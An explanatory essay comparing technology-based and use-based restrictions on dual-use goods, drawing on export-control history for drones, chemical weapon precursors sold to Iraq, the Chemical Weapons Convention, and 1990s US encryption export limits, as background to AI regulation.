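# Use-based and technology-based restrictions on AI, and how each is circumvented

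## Restricting a technology and restricting a use: the basic terms

Governments can restrict a technology itself or what people do with it. Some rules on artificial intelligence (AI) limit exports of computer chips above a certain performance, while others ban a particular use, such as making sexual deepfakes. Governments had already tried both kinds of restriction on chemicals, encryption software, drones and supercomputers. The people they meant to stop got around both kinds, usually in different ways.

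A technology-based restriction applies to an item because of its technical properties, regardless of who uses it or why. It often sets a numerical threshold for a property such as encryption key length, flying range, or operations per second. A use-based restriction applies because of what someone does with an item or intends to do with it. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder keeps it for a permitted purpose. The distinction matters because nearly everything at issue here is dual-use, meaning it has civilian uses as well as military or criminal ones. If an item had only one use, banning the item would have the same effect as banning the use.

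Few rules restrict only a technology or only a use. The US rule on missiles and drones, *§ 744.3 Restrictions on certain rocket systems* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), combines the two. A seller needs a licence for any item under US export rules, however ordinary, if the seller knows that it will help someone design, build, run or repair a drone with a range of at least 300 kilometres in one of a listed group of countries. The range is a technical property, and the rest is about use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* combines them differently. For China and four other countries, it covers only items on a set list, and only when the seller knows of a military purpose. For Russia and Belarus, a military purpose is enough, whether or not the item is on the list.

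The second rule also shows how a use-based restriction tends to become a restriction on users. It is hard to monitor how people use a machine, so the rule covers sales to armies, national police forces and intelligence services as such, along with anyone whose work supports military uses.

### How an export control works

Much of this system goes back to CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States and its allies kept strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. CoCom began in 1949 and lasted 45 years. It used lists of restricted goods, which in the early years even included typewriters. According to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, the lists were not backed by a treaty, and only the United States, among 17 members, controlled re-export, the sale of goods from the first buyer's country to another. Soviet buyers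 therefore bought through third countries, with false declarations about the final user.

In CoCom's worst scandal, in the early 1980s, the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg supplied restricted computer controls for machine tools directly to the Soviet Union rather than through a third country, and Soviet submarines became quieter. Japan's trade ministry had registered the machines as older models that were not on the lists, a false description of the technology. Norway's had recorded the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, a false description of their use. Galeev and Sastry think that CoCom worked on the whole, though they also call its results mixed.

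The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, mainly administers the present US export control system. It keeps a control list of items that sellers may not export to certain destinations without a licence, which is the Bureau's permission for a particular export or other regulated activity. A licence exception allows some sales under stated conditions without an application. According to the Bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, BIS processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025 and took an average of 62 days each. US controls also apply to goods already abroad, where re-exporting them can require a licence, as can transferring them from one owner to another within the same foreign country.

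A list of controlled items omits whatever its drafters did not think of. End-use controls, or catch-alls, which the United States introduced in 1990, address this by requiring a licence even for unlisted items when the seller knows that the goods are for a forbidden use or user. BIS can also notify a particular company that its sales to a particular buyer need a licence. Without such a notice, whether an unlisted item needs a licence under these controls depends on what the seller knew.

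The Bureau of Industry and Security defines "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. It infers that awareness when a seller consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. In 2004 the agency proposed a stricter, reasonable-person test in *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor*, with "more likely than not" replacing "high probability". The regulations still used "high probability" in August 2026.

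In practice, a seller who notices nothing odd has to do little to meet the standard. *BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags* says that exporters who see no warning signs have "no affirmative duty" to verify what a customer tells them, unless a specific rule requires it. Examples of warning signs include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers and a customer who turns down routine installation. A seller who sees such a sign must inquire, and then either resolve the doubt or stop and consult the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A firm also may not instruct its sales staff to keep customers from discussing what they want the goods for. The missile and drone rule is stricter, because a seller who knows that goods will be used for a drone in one of the listed countries needs a licence even if they cannot find out the drone's range.

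The seller usually has to rely on an end-user statement, a signed declaration in which the buyer names the final user and the purpose. The buyer's signature does not prove that this information is true.

The last safeguard is the post-shipment check, in which an officer visits the buyer, looks for the goods and tries to establish whether the buyer uses them as declared. The officer's findings lead to a rating of favourable, unfavourable or "unverified", the last when, for instance, nobody can locate the buyer or the site restricts access. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, in its *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), counted 642 approved checks against 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, or about one in 14,600. The 9.3 million includes exports of every kind, so the rate for sensitive goods was presumably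 higher. The audit also found that officers had never carried out 23 of the 642 checks, which BIS managers learned only from the auditors. After 13 checks with bad results, staff had not put the Chinese parties on the agency's watch list.

Checks before shipment are even rarer, making up 54 of the 1,840 checks that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed worldwide in fiscal 2025. The checkers are also not always neutral. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that for firearms in some high-risk regions, BIS may rely on Commerce Department staff whose main job is to promote US exports, and who may have introduced the American seller to the foreign distributor.

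### One hundred camera drones

Suppose an American dealer sells 100 camera drones to a foreign farm cooperative, which says it will use them to survey crops. A nearby army also wants camera drones.

Under one threshold rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security counts a drone as a "missile" if it can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and drones in that class need a licence for nearly every destination. A camera drone falls far short of both thresholds, so this rule doesn't stop the dealer from selling any number of them, even directly to the army. The rule's advantage is that an enforcer can apply it with a specification sheet and, in case of doubt, a test flight. Checking one drone from the crate is enough to classify all hundred, and the enforcer doesn't need to know anything about the cooperative.

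The easiest way to get around a threshold is to stay below it. An army that cannot get one large drone can buy many small ones. This is substitution, which means replacing a controlled item with an uncontrolled one that does the same job. The army can also buy a drone just below the limit and fit a better battery afterwards. A government could lower the threshold until it covered camera drones too, but then every farmer, surveyor and wedding photographer abroad who wanted one would need a licence, and the army's application would be one among a great many.

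Under the strict end-use rule that the United States applies to Russia, no item covered by US export rules may be supplied for the Russian military without a licence. With a rule like this, whether the sale of the same crate is lawful depends on what the dealer knew about the cooperative's plans. The rule targets the right thing, but an enforcer can't tell whether it was broken by opening the crate. The enforcer has to establish what the dealer knew at the time of sale, and then where the drones are six months later and what they are filming.

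A buyer can get around this rule by making a false declaration and reselling later. The cooperative declares that the drones are for crops, and the dealer may believe it if nothing looks wrong. The cooperative then resells the drones. This is diversion, which means moving an item from its declared buyer or use to a forbidden one. The resale may itself break US re-export rules, but the cooperative is abroad, and the authorities would first have to find out. If 100 drones look like too many for a dozen farms, ten cooperatives can order ten each. A post-shipment check helps only up to a point, because the drones can still be resold after an officer has counted them.

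### What makes a use hard to monitor

Both rules work poorly for camera drones, for fairly general reasons. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that nearly all technology is dual-use to some degree, so the label alone explains little about why states manage to control some weapons and not others. The paper proposes two dimensions instead.

The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the object looks like, whether the military and civilian versions go through the same development and production, where and how people deploy them, and how fast someone could convert one into the other. A battleship, for example, has heavy armour and large guns that a cargo ship lacks. When the difference is visible, limiting the object achieves most of what limiting the use would, and satellites or spies can check compliance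 from a distance. Otherwise, the parties need better intelligence or on-site inspectors, because outside observation reveals little.

The second dimension, integration, is how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends partly on how cheap it is. Inspecting a highly integrated technology can reveal more sensitive information unrelated to the agreement. An inspector who visits a nuclear plant learns little beyond nuclear work. Someone who visits a drone factory to confirm that it makes no armed drones may also learn how a commercial rival builds its power systems, and which factories an enemy would want to bomb in a war. Low distinguishability therefore increases the amount of monitoring a rule needs, and high integration increases how much each visit exposes about the inspected side. The paper places technologies with both problems in a "dead zone", where it predicts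 that agreements will fail.

To test this, they sorted 24 weapons technologies since the industrial revolution into 29 cases, because some technologies changed category over time. Long-range rockets are the clearest example. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted inspections, which the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos and the space rockets had grown larger and visibly different. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and limits on missiles followed. By contrast, as satellites spread through armies and commerce, and as spacecraft became able to dock with one another, it became impossible to tell a craft that could repair a satellite from one that could wreck it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite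 weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Civilian and military nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but nuclear technology is isolated from the rest of the economy, and states accepted intrusive inspections of it.

Five cases fall in the dead zone, among them cyber weapons and, after 2006, drones. Only one produced an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. In their appendix, Vaynman and Volpe date the change in drones to the first US commercial licence, after which civilian and military models converged. Older export limits stayed in force but covered a shrinking share of drones. In 2012, only 7 percent of drone systems fell under the main international missile regime.

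The pattern is persuasive, but some of the classifications depend on judgement. Vaynman and Volpe describe both chemical and biological weapons as having niche military uses and closely related civilian technologies throughout industry. Yet they place chemicals among the technologies that states can control with effort, and modern biotechnology in the dead zone. Had they given more weight to the size of the chemical industry, the Chemical Weapons Convention would look like a large exception to the pattern. Their cases are also agreements about weapons, mostly between governments, and leave out components. They note that semiconductors would score badly on both dimensions, but that states had little incentive to negotiate mutual limits on them. A government can impose export controls without the target country's agreement, but its officers need that country's consent to visit a buyer there.

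They expect AI to pose both problems at once, and suggest that states may do better to manage behaviour than to limit capabilities. That amounts to a preference for use-based rules, though they concede that under such rules a state can respond only after the damage is done. There is still disagreement about whether AI rules should apply to computing power, uses or companies.

### Channels without a seller

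Licences, customer checks and end-user statements all depend on there being a sale. But a lot of technology spreads through non-commercial channels, meaning routes other than sale, and each of these falls outside rules written for sellers for a different reason.

- Publication has readers and no customers. Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, most unclassified technology and software that anyone has made freely available to the public, including on the internet, falls outside US export rules altogether. Some encryption software and ready-to-run files for making guns are exceptions. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024), in *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, also exempts such research results if the researchers intend to publish them.
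- Free release puts a working product, such as a program or an AI model, where anyone can copy it. No one screens the people who download it, and the author cannot call the copies back.
- Hobby builders assemble the finished item themselves from ordinary parts, so nobody ever sells the thing that the rule describes.
- Volunteers buy at retail and give the goods away. The shop sees a normal consumer, and the army that receives the gift never appears as a buyer.
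- Personal carriage, in a suitcase or in an engineer's head, leaves no commercial shipping record to screen. The Bureau of Industry and Security does treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export", but an employer has to recognise the moment when it happens.
- Theft involves no decision by the owner to supply anyone, so a duty to vet customers has nothing to attach to.
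- Transfers between states put the supplier and the licensing authority under the same government, and a government that wants to arm an ally will not refuse itself a licence.

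## Chemicals from 1984 to 1997: supplier lists and a ban defined by purpose

In the 1980s Iraq attacked Iranian soldiers and civilians, and later its own Kurdish population, with mustard gas and nerve agents. It made these weapons mostly from industrial chemicals that it bought abroad. UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), the record of the UN inspectors who examined the programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, reports that about 95 percent of the precursors, the chemicals from which Iraq made the agents, came from outside the country.

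Until the mid-1980s Iraq hardly needed to hide these purchases, because no international controls covered dual-use chemicals. An Iraqi agency signed a contract, its bank opened a letter of credit, and the supplier shipped the goods. When dealing with outside contractors, however, the weapons programme posed as the State Establishment for Pesticide Production, according to the United Nations (2006). Foreign firms designed most of the production plants, though not as weapons plants. By 1990 more than 200 foreign suppliers had contributed to Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes. UNMOVIC concluded that only some of them knew what the goods were for.

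Early in 1984 a UN investigation found that Iraq had used chemical weapons, and several governments began to require export licences for some precursors. GAO's *Arms Control* (1991) dates the first American controls to April 1984. They covered only exports of five chemicals to Iraq and Iran.

Iraq's buyers then began to use brokers with offices in third countries, where they could get end-user certificates that named somebody other than Iraq. Several freight handlers moved the goods to a neighbouring country, and an Iraqi shipping company brought them into Iraq. There, the state oil-refining organisation handled contracts for the chemical weapons programme, because a refinery has legitimate reasons to buy chemicals. Iraq also moved much of its buying to countries that had no licensing yet, and stockpiled some items in case buying became harder. It obtained over 1,000 tons of precursors through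 these chains, and one supplier delivered several hundred tons of a key precursor against a false certificate.

Iraq obtained some of what it needed outside ordinary trade. Intelligence officers paid brokers in cash to avoid leaving a paper trail. Iraqi officers and scientists had trained abroad since the late 1960s, and in the 1980s the weapons establishments hired foreign experts as consultants. When the biological programme failed to import fermentation equipment, it took some from Iraqi facilities that had bought it earlier for legitimate work.

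### A manufacturer and a middleman

Two court cases show the same thing from the suppliers' side. Both concern thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor that manufacturers also use in textile dyeing and inks.

Alcolac, an American chemical company, sold thiodiglycol under a trade name. This account of its sales comes from *Aziz v. Alcolac* (2011), in which the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, assumed for the sake of the appeal that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. Although Customs and State Department officials had warned Alcolac about export restrictions, in late 1987 it filled a German company's order for 120 tons, about ten times its largest previous order. The chemical went to Iran by way of Singapore. Around the same time, Alcolac delivered more than a million pounds (about 450 metric tons) to a Brooklyn company that it knew was a shell, set up to buy the chemical and send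 it to Europe and onward through a Swiss firm. That shipment reached Iraq, which made it into mustard gas and used it on the Kurds.

In February 1989 Alcolac pleaded guilty to one export violation for the German order. The government never prosecuted it for the Brooklyn sale. Kurdish victims later sued the company and lost. The Fourth Circuit held that a company is liable for aiding a violation of international law only if it acted with the purpose of helping, and that the victims had not alleged enough facts to show that Alcolac did.

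The middleman in the other case was Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010), he bought more than 1,100 metric tons of thiodiglycol in the United States and Japan between April 1984 and August 1988 and supplied it to Iraq through companies in several countries. He began buying in the month the first American controls were introduced, and his first shipment reached Iraq towards the summer of 1985, so getting round those controls took about a year. The Dutch appeal court found that the other suppliers had stopped by 1984 at the latest, and that Iraq depended on him completely from 1985. If that is right, the American shipments that passed through Brooklyn must have been among his.

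Dutch judges convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes and acquitted him of complicity in genocide. They accepted that he had acted purely for profit, but this was no defence because Dutch law did not require prosecutors to prove purpose. According to International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*, the test is whether an accomplice knowingly accepted a reasonable chance of the result. The judges found that he knew Iraq was using his deliveries to make mustard gas during a war. He was sentenced to 17 years in prison, which the Supreme Court later cut by six months. The first conviction came in December 2005, about 17 years after his last shipment.

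The goods were hard to stop in transit. In 1988, American customs officers seized 118 tons of thiodiglycol bound for Iran, but six earlier shipments totaling 635 tons had already reached Iran and Iraq. (These totals probably include Alcolac's sales.) GAO found that the Customs Service had made virtually no spot checks of chemical containers at the docks because it lacked both money and agents who could handle toxic cargo.

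### From five chemicals to any item at all

The first national lists of 1984 differed, so buyers could look for a country that did not yet control the chemical they wanted. Australia proposed that the countries with controls align them. The resulting Australia Group first met in Brussels in June 1985, with 15 countries and the European Commission present. It has no charter. Members agree on common lists by consensus, and each government decides on its own licences.

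According to a chronology by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the core list had five chemicals in 1985 and only nine by the end of 1988. Members agreed to require licenses for exports of these chemicals to any country. A longer warning list covered other precursors, 41 by May 1989. Some governments required licenses for these too, while others only gave the list to their chemical companies and asked them to be careful and report suspicious orders.

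Until March 1991 the United States controlled 39 of the Group's 50 chemicals only when they were going to Iran, Iraq, Syria, Libya or four embargoed countries. A broker could therefore buy them without a licence by giving the destination as Singapore on the paperwork, provided the seller believed it. The chemical lists also did not cover the pumps, reactors and engineering advice that a weapons plant needs. Before 1991 Germany was the only country with formal licensing for chemical manufacturing equipment.

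The US Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative dealt with each of these gaps. The president's press secretary, Fitzwater (1990), announced it on 13 December 1990, four months after Iraq had invaded Kuwait. Bush (1991), in *Message to the Congress Reporting on the National Emergency*, described three regulations:

- The first extended licensing of all 50 precursors to every destination except members of the Australia Group and NATO, which made it less useful to name a buyer in some harmless country.
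- The second required licences for certain dual-use equipment going to 28 destinations.
- The third was the catch-all, for any export that the seller knew, or had heard from the government, was destined for chemical or biological weapons or missiles. It also covered Americans who knowingly helped such a project or who took part in building whole plants for precursors.

A similar rule already existed for nuclear weapons. By 1992 all three new regulations were in force and in use, according to Bush's report to Congress (Bush, 1992, in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*).

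The longer list might not have stopped Alcolac. The German buyer and the Swiss firm were both in Australia Group countries, so if the papers had named Germany or Switzerland as the destination, the first leg would have been exempt. The onward shipment would then have depended on German or Swiss licensing, so it mattered that all members agreed in May 1991 to control the 50 chemicals worldwide by the end of that year. The catch-all would have been more likely to stop Alcolac, because the order was ten times the usual size and the seller knew the customer was a shell. But prosecutors would still have had to prove what Alcolac knew about the final use. Other countries were slow to follow the American example, and the Australia Group as a whole adopted a catch-all only in June 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance*.

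The best evidence that the controls had some effect is Iraq's own acknowledgement to UNMOVIC that they significantly affected its programmes in the late 1980s. The chemical programme ran short of precursors and equipment, and the long chains of brokers and banks raised the price of what arrived. The Dutch finding that van Anraat had become the only supplier of one crucial chemical is consistent with this. However, he alone was enough to keep Iraq supplied, and he continued for about three years.

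It is harder to judge how well the controls worked overall. GAO reported that the number of countries with confirmed chemical weapons programmes had risen from about five in 1984 to over 20 in 1991, but nobody knows how many there would have been without controls. In the two years to February 1991, the Commerce Department approved 294 applications to export precursors, worth about $112 million, and denied none. This may mean that the reviews were a formality, or that people with bad intentions didn't apply.

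### The Convention's definition

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997. Unlike the suppliers' arrangements, it binds its members to give up the weapons themselves, and its definition of a weapon does not depend on a list. Article II, as published by the OPCW (the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which implements the treaty), counts each of these as a chemical weapon, even on its own:

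- any toxic chemical or precursor, unless its holder intends it for a purpose that the treaty permits and keeps it in "types and quantities" that fit that purpose;
- munitions and devices built specifically to kill or injure by means of such a chemical's toxicity;
- equipment built specifically for firing or releasing those munitions and devices.

A toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, whatever its origin or method of production. A precursor is any reactant that takes part at any stage in producing a toxic chemical.

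The treaty permits the use of toxic chemicals for four purposes. The broadest is peaceful use, which includes industry, agriculture, research, medicine and pharmaceuticals. Members may also use toxic chemicals to develop protection against chemical weapons, and for military purposes that do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare, such as a poisonous rocket fuel. The fourth purpose is law enforcement, including domestic riot control. It has caused unease, and *Maximizing the Security Benefits from the First Review Conference* (Pearson, 2002) reported concern that work on "non-lethal" chemical weapons could erode the treaty.

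The first part of the definition is the general purpose criterion. *What is a chemical weapon?*, an article on the disarmament blog The Trench, points out that the criterion makes prohibition the default, so the treaty covers newly invented poisons without amendment. A supplier list, by contrast, leaves a chemical unrestricted until someone adds it.

An inspector or a court can't tell what an owner intends by looking at a chemical, but can check what kind it is and how much there is. Under the words "types and quantities", a holder who claims a peaceful purpose must have the kind of chemical, and roughly the amount, that the purpose requires.

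### What the schedules are for

The treaty does have lists, in an annex of three schedules. Rautenbach and Kumar, in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, set out how they differ:

| | Chemicals covered | Examples | Rules on transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | High risk, with little or no permitted use | Sarin, mustard gas | Only between member states, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes; no more than 1 tonne in total at any time; 30 days' notice to the OPCW |
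| Schedule 2 | Significant risk, not made commercially in large quantities | Thiodiglycol | Only between member states since April 2000; no general limit on quantity |
| Schedule 3 | Some risk, but may have large commercial production | Phosgene, used in plastics | Allowed to non-members that certify the end use and promise not to pass the goods on |

The schedules determine what governments must declare and much of what inspectors visit, but the annex states explicitly that they do not determine what is banned. In Pearson's words, the listed chemicals "were never intended to be, and never could be, comprehensive".

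So the Convention combines a use-based ban with technology-based monitoring, and different people enforce the two. OPCW inspectors visit declared plants to check that the declarations are accurate. These visits are cooperative, and the inspectors do not act as investigators, according to the OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*. If one member suspects another of cheating, it can request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not, and the suspected state may not refuse. Otherwise, the purpose test is enforced mainly by national governments. They must take the "necessary measures" to restrict all toxic chemicals, listed or unlisted, to permitted purposes, and must make it a crime for people and companies to do what the treaty forbids states to do.

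A dye works that holds ten tonnes of thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical, has to report it if the amount is above the declaration threshold, may face inspections, and may export it only to member states. These rules apply whatever the owner intends. Under the purpose test, the ten tonnes are not a weapon if they match the firm's orders for dye, but all of them are a chemical weapon if the owner is secretly keeping them for someone who makes mustard gas. If the firm had 500 tonnes and hardly any orders, the quantity would not fit the stated purpose, and the authorities would have a case even without written evidence of the plan. They would have had an easy case against a shell company in Brooklyn that held a million pounds of thiodiglycol and had no dye works.

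Chlorine is not on any of the schedules, because industry produces more than 55 million tonnes a year and inspectors could not track it all. It is still a chemical weapon when someone releases it to hurt people, as happened later in Syria.

The Australia Group kept its own lists after the treaty took effect, and some developing countries objected. Alexander Kelle reported their complaint in UNIDIR's *The CWC Review Conference* (2002): treaty members in good standing still faced the Group's export controls, despite the treaty's promise of free trade in chemicals. The Group's position is that licensing supplements the treaty and cannot replace it. Another argument for licensing is practical, since an officer can refuse a shipment before it leaves, when there may not yet be enough evidence to persuade a court.

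### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, made sarin and released it in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The two attacks killed about 20 people. The sect bought its materials inside Japan through its own companies.

Japan was one of the stricter exporters at the time, having imposed controls on all 50 of the Australia Group's chemicals in May 1989, two years before the Group agreed that every member should. But export licences are required only for goods leaving the country, and the sect's purchases stayed in Japan. The American catch-all could not stop a sale between two Japanese companies either.

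Japan had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the treaty was not yet in force. Even if it had been, routine inspections would probably have missed the sect, because inspectors visit declared sites and a group making sarin in secret would not have declared its own. A challenge inspection would have required another government to suspect something and request one.

A general purpose criterion written into Japanese criminal law would have had the best chance of stopping the sect. Sarin is easy to list, but when a sect's front company and an ordinary manufacturer buy the same precursors, only a test of purpose can distinguish them. Such a law would have made it a crime to buy precursors for a weapon, even before any sarin existed. Japan passed a law against making or possessing sarin in April 1995, the month after the subway attack.

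Police would still have needed a reason to investigate. The "necessary measures" that the OPCW suggests include reporting requirements for chemicals that terrorists are likely to want, and these requirements can apply to domestic sales. The Australia Group's warning list already relied on companies to report unusual orders. A supplier's report that an unfamiliar customer wanted a suspiciously large amount might have given police a reason, though a front company with an office, a bank account and a plausible line of business gives suppliers little cause for suspicion.

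## Encryption from 1991 to 2000: key-length limits and exemptions for approved uses

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s, the United States tried to control its export, mainly by limiting key length, but exempted certain approved uses. Unlike the chemicals Iraq bought, which crossed borders in containers that customs officers could in principle open, the software could be sent abroad over a telephone line. People got round both the limits and the exemptions, sometimes within months. Even so, for several years most of the ordinary software that Americans sold abroad had weak encryption, which was largely what the government wanted.

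### Domestic and export versions

Before the 1970s, hardly anyone outside governments used encryption. US arms export rules covered it as military equipment, but Foley's *Regulating Contested Reality* (2019) says the rules attracted little attention until businesses began to network their computers. In 1977 the government issued the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with a 56-bit key, for its own unclassified data and also recommended it to companies. IBM's original design had a 128-bit key, and the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) notes that the shorter key clearly weakened the cipher.

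In the early 1990s the State Department still licensed encryption exports as munitions, with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Companies could generally export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. The department usually refused licences for longer keys, though it was more lenient about some uses, such as protecting financial data. The rules covered encryption software but not encrypted messages, so an American needed a licence to send a strong encryption program to Paris but not to send a letter encrypted with it.

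Large software companies responded by making two versions of each product. Smaller companies often couldn't afford to, so they sold the weak export version at home too (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, *Doomed to Repeat History?*, 2015). The export rule thus weakened encryption inside the United States, where no law limited it.

The export version of Netscape's web browser differed very little from the American one. McKay (1997), in *Fortify for Netscape*, explains that the export version contained the same ciphers and could handle long keys, but kept only 40 bits of each key secret and sent the rest unencrypted. A web server reporting on such a connection would give the key size as 128 bits and the secret key size as 40.

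In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's control list. For the next two years companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop versions that gave the authorities a way to recover the keys. At the end of 1998 the department stopped requiring this promise, and 56 bits became the general limit.

### How much difference a bit makes

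A key is a string of ones and zeros, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Someone who knows of no flaw in a cipher has to try the keys one after another, and on average will find the right one halfway through. The table shows how long that would take at 88 billion keys a second, the speed of a machine built in 1998.

| Key length | Possible keys | Average time to find the key |
|---|---|---|
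| 40 bits | 2^40, about 1.1 trillion | 6 seconds |
| 56 bits | 2^56, about 72 quadrillion | 4.7 days |
| 128 bits | 2^128, about 3.4 × 10^38 | about 6 × 10^19 years |

Lengthening a key from 40 to 56 bits multiplies the work of trying every possible key by 65,536, which is a large increase for a student using borrowed computers but a fairly small one for a government. Going from 56 to 128 bits multiplies the work by a further 4.7 × 10^21, which puts the search beyond anyone's reach.

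In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) noted that encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key. They recommended keys of at least 75 bits for data that needed protection at the time and at least 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for 20 years.

Outsiders began publicly breaking export-strength keys in the summer of 1995, after the programmer Hal Finney posted a recorded Netscape session as a challenge. Two efforts found the session's 40-bit key at almost the same time. The French researcher Damien Doligez, who was behind one of them, announced in *SSL challenge -- broken* (1995) that he had searched a little more than half of the keys in eight days. RSA Data Security, which sold encryption and wanted the limits lifted, later offered prizes for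 breaking longer keys. Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys* collects the results of these contests.

| Key found | Length | Equipment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40 bits | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days |
| August 1995 | 40 bits | Machines of about 200 volunteers | 32 hours |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | About 250 idle machines, mostly at Berkeley | 3.5 hours |
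| February 1997 | 48 bits | Up to 5,000 machines at once | 13 days |
| June 1997 | 56 bits (DES) | Up to 14,000 machines in a day | About 90 days |
| February 1998 | 56 bits (DES) | Volunteers' computers across the internet | 39 days |
| July 1998 | 56 bits (DES) | One purpose-built machine | 56 hours |

Goldberg, a graduate student, ran the Berkeley search in January 1997 and announced the result on the day the contest opened, in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* (Goldberg, 1997). His machines tried 100 billion keys an hour. At that rate, they would have taken about 41 years, on average, to find a 56-bit key.

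The cost of breaking 40-bit keys also fell quickly. After the first break, Netscape estimated that decrypting one session took at least $10,000 of computing time. In December 1995 a Massachusetts company, Integrated Computing Engines, did it for $584 on an $83,000 computer, according to a press report relayed in *Netscape 40-bit cracking. The new computing benchmark?* (Weld Pond, 1995). Blaze and colleagues calculated that a $400 circuit board, run continuously for three years, could find 40-bit keys for eight cents each.

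The argument then moved to 56-bit keys. The NSA estimated that a Cray supercomputer could search all of them in under 453 days. Blaze and Diffie replied that a general-purpose supercomputer is a poor and expensive tool for searching keys. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, settled the matter by building a better tool, an ordinary personal computer connected to a large array of custom chips. Building it took less than a year and, according to EFF, cost less than $250,000. EFF (1999) reported that in January 1999 the machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers together found another 56-bit DES key in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

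Blaze and colleagues had expected $300,000 worth of custom chips to find a DES key in three hours on average, but EFF's machine would have needed almost five days. That roughly fortyfold error amounts to only five or six bits of key length. A threshold fixed in bits was bound to weaken as computers improved, as were the performance limits on computers in the same decade. The government announced unconditional export of 56-bit products in September 1998, two months after EFF had shown that it could break 56-bit encryption.

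### Secrecy from authentication alone

The export rules exempted software that only authenticates messages. Such software attaches a number called a message authentication code, or MAC, to each message. The sender computes the MAC from the message and a secret key shared with the receiver, who then repeats the calculation. If the two results match, the message comes from someone who holds the key and nobody has altered it. Anyone can still read the message, so the government had no reason to object.

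Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of the RSA cipher, showed how to get secrecy out of this. Rivest (1998), in *Chaffing and Winnowing*, describes a procedure in which nobody encrypts anything:

1. Alice cuts her message to Bob into packets of one bit each and numbers them.
2. She computes a MAC for each packet from its number, its bit and the secret key, and attaches it. At this point the message is still readable by anyone.
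3. For every packet, somebody adds a fake one ("chaff") with the same number, the opposite bit and a random number in place of the MAC. This needs no key, so Charles, who runs Alice's internet connection, can do it without her help.
4. Bob's software recomputes the MACs and throws away every packet that fails, as it would do anyway with forged or damaged ones. This is the winnowing, and what remains is the message.

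Suppose Alice sends the three bits 1, 0, 1. The line to Bob then carries something like this:

| Packet number | Bit | MAC | Origin (invisible to an eavesdropper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 482115 | Charles |
| 1 | 1 | 907362 | Alice |
| 2 | 0 | 118540 | Alice |
| 2 | 1 | 663027 | Charles |
| 3 | 0 | 350918 | Charles |
| 3 | 1 | 274406 | Alice |

An eavesdropper sees both a 0 and a 1 in every position and can't tell which is real, because checking a MAC requires the secret key. Bob, who has the key, keeps Alice's three packets. With 64-bit MACs, a random number passes his check only once in 2^64 attempts.

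In this form the method is very inefficient. Each packet uses about 100 bits to carry one bit of the message, and the fake packets, or chaff, double that. Rivest proposes that Alice first transform the whole message in a way that uses no key and that anyone can undo, but only if they have every piece. She can then send blocks of 1,024 bits and add fairly few fake ones, because an eavesdropper has to pick out exactly the right set.

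Alice's program only authenticates messages, so it qualified for the exemption. Charles only adds junk, so he has no key to surrender. Rivest concedes that the procedure counts as encryption if the law defines encryption as any technique for achieving secrecy. A government could also demand the authentication keys, but whoever holds them can forge messages and control computers that take orders over a network. US officials had long said they did not want these keys.

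The New York Times reported within days that chaffing and winnowing might circumvent export policy. *Rivest's Chaffing and Winnowing* (Young, 1998) circulated the article. The technique worked better as an argument about export policy than as a product, because anyone who wanted secrecy in 1998 could download a strong encryption program for free, with far less overhead.

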